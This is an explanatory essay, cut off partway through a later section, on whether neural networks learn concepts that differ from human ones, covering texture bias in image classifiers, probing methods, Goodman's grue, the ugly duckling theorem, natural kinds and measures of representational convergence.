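# Whether machine-learned concepts differ from human ones, and how to treat the anomalies models flag

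## What a learned concept is

Machine learning builds computer systems by fitting them to examples instead of writing out rules for them. To make a program that sorts photographs of animals, for instance, designers supply many labelled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes a definition of a cat or chooses which differences between photographs will affect the program's answers. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how far the resulting distinctions match the ones people draw. The disagreement matters in practice because such systems sometimes report patterns that no person can find in the data, and these may be mistakes, by-products of the system's own processing, or discoveries.

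### From an input to a verdict

Most of the evidence comes from artificial neural networks. The simplest case is a classifier, a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. The network receives a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, about 150,000 for a picture 224 pixels on a side. These pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and puts the total through a fixed function. The last layer produces a probability for every class, and the class with the highest probability is the classifier's output.

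A feature is any measurable property of an input that a model can compute and use. Formally, it is a function from inputs to numbers. The amount of red in a photograph is a feature, and so is the output of any unit in the network. The network's representation of a photograph is the pattern of internal numbers that encodes it. The classifier also divides all possible photographs into groups that receive the same label, and this division is called a partition.

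People also partition things, and they do so in different ways. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, gives the example of speakers of different languages, who divide the same palette of colour chips into different numbers of named regions. As the number changes, boundaries move across the whole palette. Räz suggests that the concepts in a network with limited room may depend on one another in a similar way, though colours are a convenient case because they exclude one another and form no hierarchy.

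Training requires a measure of error, called the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label, which is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as it falls. The training procedure repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower the average loss. A distinction is therefore important in training to the extent that drawing it lowers the loss, but important to a person when something they want, fear or need to do depends on it. The choice of loss alone can make these two kinds of importance differ. Freiesleben (2023) notes in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that one may think it worse to mistake a leopard for an elephant than for a cheetah, yet a loss that counts every error as 1 treats the two mistakes alike.

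### Eight pictures and a ninth

Suppose the training set is eight photographs from a clothing catalogue, four of knitted sweaters and four of smooth leather shoes. A person who sorts them by shape and a model that sorts them by fine texture both score 100%. They would disagree about a ninth photograph, of a knitted shoe, which the person would label a shoe and the model would label a sweater.

| Picture | Shape | Texture | Label | Person's verdict (by shape) | Model's verdict (by texture) |
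|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | sweater | knitted | sweater | sweater | sweater |
| 5–8 | shoe | smooth | shoe | shoe | shoe |
| 9 | shoe | knitted | none | shoe | sweater |

The two rules sort the first eight pictures the same way and disagree only on the ninth. Training won't necessarily correct the model. With no useful feature, the model gives each label a probability of one half, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 per picture. Once it uses texture to give the correct label a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01. Learning shape as well can then reduce the loss by at most 0.01, although shape alone would have reduced it as much as texture did. How much a distinction reduces a learner's loss therefore depends on what the learner has already learned.

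The eight pictures support both rules equally, so something else must determine which one a learner adopts. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. In a network, this bias comes largely from the architecture, the starting weights and the training method. Freiesleben, who gives the example of sweaters and shoes, lists the kinds of feature such a network could use. It might use the shape that defines the class, or cues that make the class likely. People use some of these cues, such as shoelaces, and ignore others, such as a texture typical of sweaters. The network might also use accidents of the dataset, such as the background. Some of the cues people ignore are non-robust features, whose link to the label breaks under tiny changes to the picture.

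Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, ran an experiment close to this example. They generated 100,000 images from ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and trained networks on selections in which two of these properties predicted the label perfectly. The networks favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture, and the less favoured property sometimes became harder to read from the network than it had been before training. The order matched how easily a simple classifier could read each property from the untrained network, so in this case the bias could be predicted before training. The preference for shape over texture was the reverse of the catalogue example, which suggests that the property a network favours depends partly on the images.

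Networks trained on ordinary photographs have tended to rely more on texture than on shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that blend the shape of one object with the texture of another. They showed them to people and to convolutional networks (CNNs, an architecture designed for images) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Among answers that matched either cue, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50, a standard CNN, 22.1%. When the researchers trained the same architecture on photographs restyled after random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, it chose the shape 81% of the time. Other changes to training also matter. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that training modelled on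 human visual development makes models rely more on shape, and *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes generative models as relying on shape much more than traditional CNNs do.

Researchers dispute the size of the gap, and for a while they also disputed its direction. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the blended pictures do not show both cues clearly even to people. They also point out that a ratio doesn't show how often a network recognises anything, since 8% correct by shape and 2% by texture gives the same score as 80% and 20%. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) objects that the texture in these pictures includes colour and pieces of outline. It instead degrades one cue at a time in ordinary pictures and measures how much accuracy a network loses. On that test, shape seemed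 to matter more.

In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) replied that the two kinds of degradation had removed different amounts of information about the category. When they compared conditions that did equal damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which removes texture, than from warping, which disrupts shape. Their measure of damage relies on hand-designed image measurements and 800 pictures, so it could still change. For now, the evidence suggests that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape because of how people usually train them, not because of a fixed property of machines.

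### Concepts and functional proxies

Whether a network that sorts sweaters by their knit has a concept of a sweater depends on how "concept" is defined. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, the philosopher of science Boge (2024) observes that a demanding enough definition rules networks out by fiat, and therefore starts from a modest standard developed partly for animals. By this standard, a concept is stable enough to reuse, open to revision, combinable with other concepts and not tied to one stimulus, so its holder can use it when the thing is absent. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp gives the example of a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and a third dog always as a threat. The dog seems to combine representations of two individuals with representations of two roles.

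A concept is a reusable way of grouping things that helps its holder recognise, predict or act. It does not need a name. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and add that it need not have a natural human description. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By that test, "smartphone" was not a human concept a century ago. People may likewise come to acquire a machine-only concept, meaning one that a model uses and people do not have.

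Even by the modest standard, Boge credits networks only with functional concept proxies. These are internal structures that play the same causal role as a concept within some set of tasks but not outside it. Part of his evidence is a 2018 experiment by David Bau and colleagues on a network that generates pictures. Switching off units associated with trees removed trees from the pictures, so those units played part of a concept's causal role. But other units produced smudges of greyish violet, and switching these off improved the pictures. A person who knows what a bed is would be unlikely to learn that such smudges belong with beds. Boge infers that the network had learned correlations between groups of pixels and had no grasp of beds.

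Boge's more general argument is that a network trained to minimise one preset loss has no adequate way to enrich an idea by connecting it to others. A student who starts with a vague idea of epigenetics does this over the years.

Neither argument is conclusive, and Boge does not claim otherwise. The smudges come from a flaw in one generator. A single loss can also produce many kinds of distinctions, as it does in language models trained to predict the next word, although these do not by themselves amount to the rich interconnection Boge means. Boge also expects the case for real concepts to grow stronger as networks take in several kinds of input, which many now do.

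The comparison with people can go ahead on either view, because its results don't depend on what the structures are called. Researchers can check whether a model and a person sort the same cases the same way, which internal structures drive the model's sorting, and whether its groupings predict anything in new data. Boge's own main worry, the "Actually Smart Hans" problem, depends on this comparison. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language, and researchers use the name for networks that succeed through irrelevant cues. In Boge's problem, a network instead succeeds through proxies for real features of the data that no scientist has a concept of. The name given to the structures does affect what to expect on unfamiliar data, since a proxy by definition fails somewhere.

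### Reading a concept from a representation

The standard tool for finding concepts inside a network is the probe, which *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes as a classifier trained to predict some property from a model's representations. To test the catalogue model for shape, researchers would keep its weights fixed, run pictures of objects with known shapes through it and record the representation *h* of each picture at some layer. They would then fit a simple rule, usually a weighted sum *Wh* + *b*, that predicts shape from *h*. If the rule also works on pictures they held back, the representation contains information about shape. Because a flexible probe can succeed by memorising, careful researchers fit another to random labels and subtract its accuracy. If the probes score 90% on the real labels and 85% on random ones, the result is only weak evidence that the model represents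 shape.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. The catalogue model could sort purely by texture even if a probe could easily read shape from it. Hermann and Lampinen found something similar in networks they had trained to classify by one property, where the irrelevant properties became harder to read but stayed readable above chance. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes beat chance even for a property that was random noise with respect to the network's task.

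Huang and Chang (2025) show in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* that a probe can read information that a network doesn't use. They trained a network to count up to ten objects in a picture. In its final layers, a probe could read the total from the numbers belonging to a single object with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those numbers with ones from a picture with a different total didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probe accuracy was poor but swaps did change the answer. To show that a model uses information, researchers have to intervene, either with a swap like this or by deleting the direction a probe has found, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues caution that deletion can also mislead, because the behaviour may survive if the network holds the same information elsewhere.

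How readable a property is to a probe also differs from how much it matters to the loss. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 linguistic properties, such as part of speech, through the training of two small language models. At 19 points in training, they measured how sensitive the loss was to changes along the directions a probe had found, correcting for the effects of random directions and random labels. Sensitivity first peaked before readability rose most steeply for 11 of the 12 properties in one model and 9 in the other. For several properties, sensitivity then fell while the probe's score stayed high.

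Freiesleben accordingly sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must become active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or altering it must remove or change the concept's contribution to the prediction. The popular idea that single units store human concepts meets neither condition well. In a 2017 study, Bau and colleagues matched units to labelled regions of images, but they counted an overlap of only 4% as a match, and up to 37 units matched "airplane". Follow-up work found that removing units reduced performance on a class by around 8% on average. There is better evidence that networks learn some human concepts in a more spread-out form. Engineers routinely reuse parts of a network trained on one task for another, which would not work if the network had learned only patterns peculiar to its first dataset. Freiesleben concludes that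 networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts.

Räz points out that researchers identify a concept from examples, and any set of examples fits more than one concept. Interventions do not remove this difficulty. Where a person sees an airplane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. This is the same as the catalogue problem, except that the researcher is now in the learner's position. Räz recommends combining methods that have different weaknesses and trusting what they agree on, but grants that the result is only as good as the methods used.

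### An unexpected verdict

One of the pictures made by Geirhos and colleagues has the shape of a tabby cat and the skin of an elephant. Almost anyone would see a cat, but ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%, and its next two answers were a lemur and a black swan. An answer that conflicts with people's in this way is a flag, and so is a model's report that a case or pattern is unusual. This flag is easy to explain because the experimenters added the elephant skin themselves. The network responded to something that was in the picture but that people discount. When a model flags a medical scan or a patch of sky, nobody has a record of what went into the image, so the people who receive the flag have to find out whether it corresponds to anything real.

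## The argument that machines divide the world differently

The cat with an elephant's skin misled one kind of network, and different training made the same architecture rely on shape instead. That case alone gives no reason to expect other learned systems to divide things differently from people. The more general reason for expecting it is an argument with four premises:

1. Any finite set of data fits many partitions equally well.
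2. People's preference among these partitions comes from evolution, their senses, their languages and their purposes.
3. A learned system's preference comes from its training data, its objective and its architecture.
4. Where these pressures differ, the partitions that matter will differ too.

The conclusion is that learned systems will rely on some distinctions that people don't use and ignore others that people care about. Few people dispute that the same data can be grouped in many ways. Most of the disagreement is about the last premise, because if the world itself comes in groups, the same groupings might serve both people and machines.

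### Grue and the ugly duckling

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example of data that fit two ways of dividing the world. A thing is "grue" if it is green before a chosen date, here 1 January 2050, or blue after it. Every emerald anyone has examined was green and therefore also grue. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two statements predict different colours for emeralds in 2051.

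Whether green or grue seems contrived depends on which words a person grew up with. Goodman showed this with a second invented word, "bleen", for things that are blue before 2050 or green after it. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" could define green as "grue before 2050 and bleen afterwards", and to them green would look contrived. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, recounts how Goodman tried several ways of ruling grue out, such as objecting to its mention of a particular time. Each failed because the same objection could apply to green. Goodman concluded that the only reason to favour green is its entrenchment, meaning its established place in the ways people classify things and justify beliefs, though its entrenchment could be a historical accident.

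Ordinary words leave the same freedom in how to classify new cases. If the clothing catalogue gained ten new pictures, we could label them as sweaters or shoes in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, all consistent with the original eight labels.

Satosi Watanabe, a physicist who worked on pattern recognition, proved in the 1960s that counting shared properties cannot establish which things are alike. The result is called the "ugly duckling theorem", after Hans Christian Andersen's story. For two swans and a duckling, each possible property can be treated as the set of animals that have it. Three animals form 2³ = 8 sets, so there are eight properties.

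| Animals that have the property | Swan A and swan B | Swan A and duckling | Swan B and duckling |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | both lack it | both lack it | both lack it |
| swan A | differ | differ | both lack it |
| swan B | differ | both lack it | differ |
| duckling | both lack it | differ | differ |
| swan A, swan B | share it | differ | differ |
| swan A, duckling | differ | share it | differ |
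| swan B, duckling | differ | differ | share it |
| all three | share it | share it | share it |

The two objects in any pair share two properties, both lack two, and differ on the other four. By this count, the duckling is as similar to each swan as the swans are to each other. The same is true of larger collections, since any two of *n* objects share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties. To make the swans more alike, someone has to give some properties more weight than others, and the count itself doesn't determine those weights. If the property that belongs only to the two swans counts three times, the swans score 4 for shared properties and the other pairs still score 2.

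An obvious objection is that the theorem counts all properties equally, although no animal or machine could detect most of them. A classifier that receives only the colour values of a photograph can't compute grue, because it isn't given the date. Learners can also favour short descriptions, and this preference is less arbitrary than Goodman's puzzle makes it seem. A program of fixed length can translate between any two general-purpose programming languages, so the shortest description of something in one language can be longer than in the other by at most a fixed amount. With enough data, learners that favour short descriptions should therefore reach much the same predictions whichever language they start from.

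But the fixed limit can be large compared with the data anyone has. Anyone who makes the complaint also accepts the premise the argument needs, that something other than the data determines which partition is chosen. A learner's inputs and its language for describing them partly determine that choice. Philosophers have found it hard to say why some properties deserve special treatment. *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) sets aside highly disjunctive properties, of which grue is a mild example, but acknowledges that justifying this is notoriously difficult.

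### Where human preferences come from

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in 1969 that evolution explains why people prefer green to grue. Human senses and minds evolved to make some similarities stand out, because noticing them helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce. Recognising green things was useful to those ancestors, and recognising grue things would have added nothing. People therefore have some reason to trust the features that strike them as natural, although later evidence can override it.

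The senses also limit which differences people can notice. A typical person has three kinds of colour-detecting cell, while many animals, and some people, have four. Suppose for simplicity that a bird has the three human kinds and a fourth that responds to ultraviolet light. Two feathers that produce the responses (40, 55, 30, 10) and (40, 55, 30, 70) in the bird would look quite different to it, but identical to a person, whose eyes produce only the first three responses. Buckner notes that such contrasts may explain why a mating display that looks bland to people appeals to birds. He counts the extra colours as real patterns in the plumage, even though most people cannot see them.

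Categories also differ with language and purpose. In Dyirbal, an Australian language, one class of nouns includes women, fire and various dangerous things. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses this class as an example of a category whose members share too little to support predictions. In *Clustering Nature at Its Joints*, Li (2022) compares the periodic table with a table that sorts the elements by whether doorknobs contain them, which a doorknob manufacturer might find useful. In *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About ‘Natural Kinds’*, the philosopher Ingo Brigandt argues that nobody can properly study a kind without also studying the aims that lead people to refer to it.

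Quine's explanation also supports an objection to the argument. If natural selection favoured people who noticed real regularities, then human preferences are evidence about the world, and a machine that predicts well should come to share them. This objection has some force, but selection could act only on differences that affected survival and reproduction at the scale of human bodies. Quine also thought the innate sense of similarity was only a starting point. Mature sciences, he wrote, would eventually "slough off the muddy old notion of kind or similarity piecemeal", keeping whichever features led to well-confirmed and fruitful theories. Zoologists, for instance, stopped grouping whales with fish. Human biology therefore does not fix human concepts, and people may come to adopt distinctions that a machine found first.

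Buckner applies this reasoning to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a network classifies them differently but people do not. The features responsible are unnatural in Quine's sense, since people do not respond to them, but some experiments suggest that they help predict the correct labels of ordinary pictures. Buckner argues that Quine gave people a reason to start with familiar features, but not to reject unfamiliar ones. Neural networks may offer science a different starting point, less constrained by human evolution. If using the features they find improved scientific prediction and control, someone who accepts Quine's standard should accept those features too. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) adds that it is hard to justify avoiding them without assuming that human perception sets the standard.

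He cautions that some of these features may be artefacts of the network's processing, and that explanations in terms of features nobody can grasp might never give people a sense of understanding.

Buckner's argument removes a reason for dismissing unfamiliar features, but it doesn't show that any particular one is worth following. Scientists accept that birds see colour differences people miss, because instruments can measure ultraviolet light and experiments can test whether it affects the birds' choices. A feature found by a network needs similar evidence from outside the network.

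### What models inherit from people

The experiments on shape and texture support the premise that data, objective and architecture determine which features a learned system relies on. But people choose all three, and they also write the labels and most of the text that language models learn from. The pressures that shape a machine's concepts may therefore come largely from people, if indirectly.

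This objection is strongest for language models. A model can better predict the next words in the transcript of a murder trial if it distinguishes murder from manslaughter as lawyers do, because that distinction mattered to the people who produced the text. Something similar happens between any two learners that share a world. A system that has to predict what people will do benefits from modelling the categories they act on, even if it has no other use for them. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on whether advanced AI would think in human terms, raises the stronger possibility that anything that successfully learned a human language would thereby have acquired the concepts its words express, a view it calls partly correct.

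Models inherit human concepts only partly, for several reasons. Labels determine which answers count as correct, but not how a network reaches them. The catalogue model inherited the human category "sweater" but used texture to apply it. Text also contains many regularities that hardly any reader cares about. For instance, scanning software makes characteristic spelling errors when it transcribes old books, and a model that recognises a scanned page can predict those errors better. Learning to distinguish scanned pages from other text can therefore reduce the model's loss, just as learning to distinguish murder from manslaughter can.

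Scientific data can be further from human categories than text is. A system trained on the output of a telescope or a gene sequencer may have no labels. Even so, people chose what the instrument would record, at what resolution and from which objects. A network trained only on visible-light images, for example, cannot find a pattern in X-rays. A model trained on raw measurements therefore still inherits something from people, but this is mainly a set of limits on what it can detect, rather than the many human distinctions available to a model trained on text.

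### Whether the world has joints

Even if people and machines face different pressures, they may divide the world in the same way. Plato compared good classification to carving an animal at its joints, and many philosophers hold that nature has such joints and call the resulting groups natural kinds. They disagree about what these kinds are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* lists irreducible entities, universals and clusters of properties among the candidates. The practical claim is that if nature has joints, any sufficiently good predictor should find them, whatever its history.

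The periodic table is a good example. Dmitri Mendeleev's first version had gaps for undiscovered elements, and as Li notes, he correctly predicted some of their properties. It is hard to imagine making such predictions from a table based on doorknobs, whereas an element's place in the periodic table tells a chemist many other things about it.

Franklin-Hall identifies two general facts about the world that would lead different inquirers to the same categories. One is that properties come in clusters. An animal with feathers usually also has a beak, lays eggs and keeps a steady body temperature, so someone interested in beaks and someone interested in eggs will often both arrive at the category of birds. The other is that some kinds of thing play many roles. Neurons release chemical signals in response to chemical signals, which helps to explain the behaviour of snails as well as seals, so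 scientists who study quite different behaviour would still need the category of neurons.

On this basis Franklin-Hall defines natural kinds as "categorical bottlenecks", categories that serve actual inquirers well and would also serve most inquirers whose aims and abilities differ somewhat from theirs. Many starting points therefore lead to the same few categories. Under this definition, natural kinds depend partly on minds, but different minds should still agree a good deal about them.

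How much agreement it predicts depends on how different the inquirers are. Franklin-Hall notes that some immune-system features vary widely within a species, so an animal can resemble members of another species more closely than its own in these features. Patterns of tooth wear can depend on where an animal lives and also cut across species. Scientists who studied only the effects of such features would need different categories.

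Franklin-Hall also imagines one scientist who wants to capture every detail of every individual and another who cares only about the coarsest patterns. Both would use categories that seem strange to other people, and both could succeed by their own standards. So the claim that any good predictor will divide the world the same way leaves out what the predictor is trying to predict. Franklin-Hall's account covers inquirers who are somewhat similar to people, so it doesn't guarantee that a network with a very different objective and inputs would share our categories.

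### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has tried to explain mathematically why very different minds might form similar concepts. His natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the observation that most details of a thing have no noticeable effect far away. The Sun contains roughly 10⁵⁷ atoms, but an astronomer can predict the Earth's orbit using only about seven numbers to describe the Sun: its mass, three coordinates for position and three for velocity. The information relevant at a distance is low-dimensional, meaning that a few numbers can carry it. A mind with limited memory should find such summaries useful, so a wide variety of minds should use similar ones.

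Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell later made this more precise. Suppose someone flips a bent coin 2,000 times, and one observer sees the first 1,000 flips and another the last 1,000. Their estimates of the chance of heads will usually agree to within a few percentage points. The chance of heads is redundant, because either half of the data is enough to estimate it. It also mediates between the halves, because someone who already knows it learns nothing more about one half from seeing the other. Wentworth and Lorell call a summary with both properties a natural latent. Roughly, if two observers make the same predictions about the data but model the data differently, a natural latent in one model can be translated into the other.

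The hypothesis implies that capable systems will rarely do without these summaries, because doing so takes far more data or computation. It does not imply that a mind must use them. An astronomer with unlimited computing power, for example, could track every atom in the Sun.

Critics reply that the usefulness of a summary depends on the observer's senses and goals. Seven numbers are enough for the Earth's orbit, but someone who runs a power grid also needs to know about magnetic storms on the Sun, and a physicist with a neutrino detector receives information about the Sun's core that no optical telescope can provide. Goals matter even when two systems receive exactly the same data. If two robots with little memory handle the same parcels, the one that balances the load in a van has reason to summarise each parcel by its weight, while the one that sorts for delivery has reason to use the postcode.

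Defenders can accept all this. They hold that there are a limited number of good ways to summarise the world, and that weak or specialised systems use some of them while very capable and general systems use nearly all. Weight and postcode are both among these summaries, and a robot that had to predict the other robot's behaviour would need both.

This reply saves the hypothesis but weakens its consequences. If different minds use different parts of a shared set of summaries, a machine may use some that people have never needed, and these would be machine-only concepts until people learned them. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since it applies only where a natural latent exists. It is an empirical question how many of the distinctions that matter to people or machines meet its conditions. The hypothesis is most convincing where many separate observations carry the same information, as the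 coin flips do, and less convincing for patterns that appear in only one kind of measurement.

### Clustering algorithms and natural kinds

Clustering algorithms sort data into groups without labels, so they offer a more direct way to examine whether machines find the divisions that exist in nature. The philosopher David Watson argued in 2023 that people learn to identify natural kinds through clustering algorithms "or something very much like them". Another philosopher, Tom Sterkenburg, objected that the algorithms themselves contribute too little to support this. Mollema (2024) describes the exchange in *Responding to the Watson-Sterkenburg debate on clustering algorithms and natural kinds* and defends a position between the two.

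One of Watson's examples is *k*-means, which divides data into a chosen number of groups, *k*. It looks for the division with the smallest sum of squared distances between the items and the centres of their groups. Somebody must first decide how to measure distance, and Sterkenburg argues that this decision largely determines which groups result.

The choice of units can change how the algorithm groups the same objects. For example, it might have to divide four stones into two groups, where the stones have every combination of two lengths, 10 and 12 centimetres, and two weights, 1 and 2 kilograms. With lengths in centimetres and weights in kilograms, grouping by length gives a total squared distance of 1 and grouping by weight gives 4, so the algorithm groups by length. With weights in grams, grouping by length gives 1,000,000 and grouping by weight still gives 4, so the algorithm groups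 by weight. Analysts usually rescale their measurements so that the result does not depend on units, but the choice of scale is a further assumption about which differences matter.

Sterkenburg's second objection is that clustering has no clear standard of success. He cites a theorem that Jon Kleinberg proved in 2002, which shows that no clustering algorithm can satisfy three plausible requirements together:

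- Multiplying all distances by the same number should leave the groups unchanged.
- Every possible partition should be the answer for some set of distances.
- Moving items closer to others in their group, and further from items in other groups, should leave the groups unchanged.

The theorem's last requirement is open to doubt, so the theorem is less damaging than it sounds. Moving some members of a group closer together can reveal a subgroup, which an algorithm might be right to separate.

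According to Mollema, Watson replied that he had never meant that every clustering algorithm finds natural kinds. He also refused to separate an algorithm from the choices that go into it, such as the distance measure, because little would be left of any learning algorithm without them. He proposed judging success by generalisation and by stability, which means that the groups reappear when the algorithm runs on different samples of the data. Mollema finds Sterkenburg too severe, because an imperfect algorithm can still help scientists to approximate natural kinds. He also finds Watson too optimistic about how closely everyday categories match scientific ones. People use the word "water", for instance, for many liquids that contain much besides H₂O.

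Stability alone can't show which grouping is better, because with thousands of stones close to the four combinations of length and weight, both groupings would reappear in sample after sample, each under its own choice of units. A better test is whether a grouping predicts properties that weren't used to form it. If the long stones were also harder than the short ones and contained different minerals, while the heavy and light stones differed only in weight, that would be a good reason to prefer the grouping by length. This is the kind of clustering that Franklin-Hall describes, and it would support the grouping whether a person or an algorithm had proposed it. Clustering algorithms can therefore suggest natural kinds, but their output alone doesn't show that they have found any.

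### Three versions of the conclusion

The most modest version of the conclusion, that people and machines share concepts but give them different weights, survives every objection above. For instance, a model whose loss counts every error equally can share people's categories of animals but not their view of which confusions are serious. This version is compatible with the world having natural joints and with models learning from human text, because it requires only that a model's loss measure something other than what people care about, as it nearly always does.

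A stronger version of the argument holds that machines will have concepts that people lack. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* expects this in some areas but not others. For everyday objects such as dogs and chairs, it expects advanced systems to settle on much the same features that people use, because there may be no better way to pick them out. It expects more divergence in mathematics and fundamental physics, where people have repeatedly replaced their own concepts with more useful ones. It also expects systems to form new concepts for particular tasks, as people made "pawn" for chess, in areas where people have had no reason to invent any.

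Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects AI to think in ways very unlike people, places the main differences elsewhere. Commenting on a 2024 post by Wentworth, he wrote that he would not be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI, since these help to predict the natural world. He expected more divergence in concepts about actions, and most in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings. His example is "easy to understand", which depends on who is trying to understand, and an AI may have nothing like human effort. The two views are partly compatible, because a system could have the concept of an electron and also physical concepts that nobody has thought of yet. Both are forecasts based on general reasoning, and measurements of actual models are better evidence where they exist.

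In the strongest version of the argument, some machine concepts cannot be translated into human ones, or some human concepts into machine ones. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (Wentworth, 2024), the post on which Yudkowsky commented, explores what would follow if this were true. It suggests that a faithful translation of a human concept into a system's internal language might be too long to fit in the system. People could then not give the system reliable instructions or properly interpret what they found inside it. Wentworth thinks there is about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about AI concepts being fundamentally alien.

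The arguments about grue and the duckling don't support this version, because a concept can differ from every human concept and still be easy to teach. Grue, for example, is unfamiliar but can be explained in a single sentence.

The length of descriptions is a more serious obstacle. There are 2³⁰⁰ ways to pick out a group from 300 objects, but fewer than 2²⁹⁰ descriptions that use fewer than 290 binary digits, so fewer than one in a thousand groups can have a description that short. For nearly all the rest, people can do little better than list the members. But most of these groups are useless for prediction, so a learner has no reason to adopt them. When a group is useful, people can at least describe it by what it predicts. Suppose a network picked out certain heart scans by a pattern too complicated to state, and the patients later had heart attacks unusually often. Doctors could refer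 to "the scans that precede heart attacks". They would understand what the group was useful for, but would still need the network to identify which scans belonged to it.

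## How far human and machine concepts agree when measured

If nature is divided into categories that any good predictor should find, models should become more like one another as they improve, even when their training differs, and also more like people. These are separate predictions, because models that learned from much the same web pages could agree closely with one another while all differing from people in the same way.

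### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained with different data, objectives and kinds of input. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same event, and a model that learns enough from either should recover something about the event. The idea is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it is about representations that researchers can measure.

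The paper gives several reasons to expect convergence. Few representations can serve many tasks at once, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possibilities. Larger models can get closer to the best available solution, and networks tend to learn simple solutions.

Huh and colleagues also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world. The learner there has to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. The best such learner makes the similarity of two observations *a* and *b* equal, up to a constant, to

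log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)) ],

which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If snow and sledges each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 4%, the value is ln(0.04/0.01), or about 1.39. When every event has exactly one picture and one caption, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for captions. A model trained on images and a model trained on text would then learn the same similarities.

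The paper acknowledges that real pictures and captions do not correspond in this way. It is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a description of a total solar eclipse leaves out much of what a witness sees. The argument works better for colour. The researchers made one map of colours from how often they occur together in photographs and others from language models. In all of them, the distances between colours resembled those that people perceive.

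### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers can compare two networks by looking at which items each one places close together. They can't compare them number by number, because the fifth number in one representation has no particular counterpart in the other. For each item, Huh and colleagues found the *k* nearest neighbours in each representation, counted how many neighbours the two lists shared, and divided by *k*. They then averaged the results over all the items.

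Suppose a vision model and a language model each represent five things by a single number. The vision model, which is sensitive to colour, puts the lemon at 1, the canary at 2, the banana at 4, the sparrow at 8 and the owl at 9. The language model puts the lemon at 1, the banana at 2, the canary at 6, the sparrow at 7 and the owl at 9. With *k* = 2, the neighbours are:

| Item | Vision model's neighbours | Language model's neighbours | Share in common |
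|---|---|---|---|
| lemon | canary, banana | banana, canary | 1 |
| banana | canary, lemon | lemon, canary | 1 |
| canary | lemon, banana | sparrow, owl | 0 |
| sparrow | owl, banana | canary, owl | 0.5 |
| owl | sparrow, banana | sparrow, canary | 0.5 |

The average is 3/5, or 0.6, which is only 0.1 above chance. Two unrelated representations of *n* items would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, which here is 0.5. The score also depends on *k*. With one neighbour per item, only the owl's neighbour matches and the score is 0.2, slightly below the chance level of 0.25. With four neighbours, every list contains all the other items, so the score is 1 whatever the models have learned.

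Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed well on a range of tasks were more alike than those that performed badly. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions, using the ten nearest neighbours of each item (*k* = 10). Language models that were better at predicting text tended to share more neighbours with vision models. The highest scores were only about 0.16, which is some sixteen times the chance level but means that fewer than two neighbours in ten were the same. The paper leaves open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

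### The dispute over chance

Neighbour overlap ignores most distances, so researchers also use global measures. A common one is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities of all pairs of items in two representations. Raw CKA scores between vision and language models also rose as the models grew. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher scores by chance for two reasons. First, representations with more numbers per item have more accidental similarity when the set of items is small. Second, larger models tend to have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so a deeper model has more chances of a high score.

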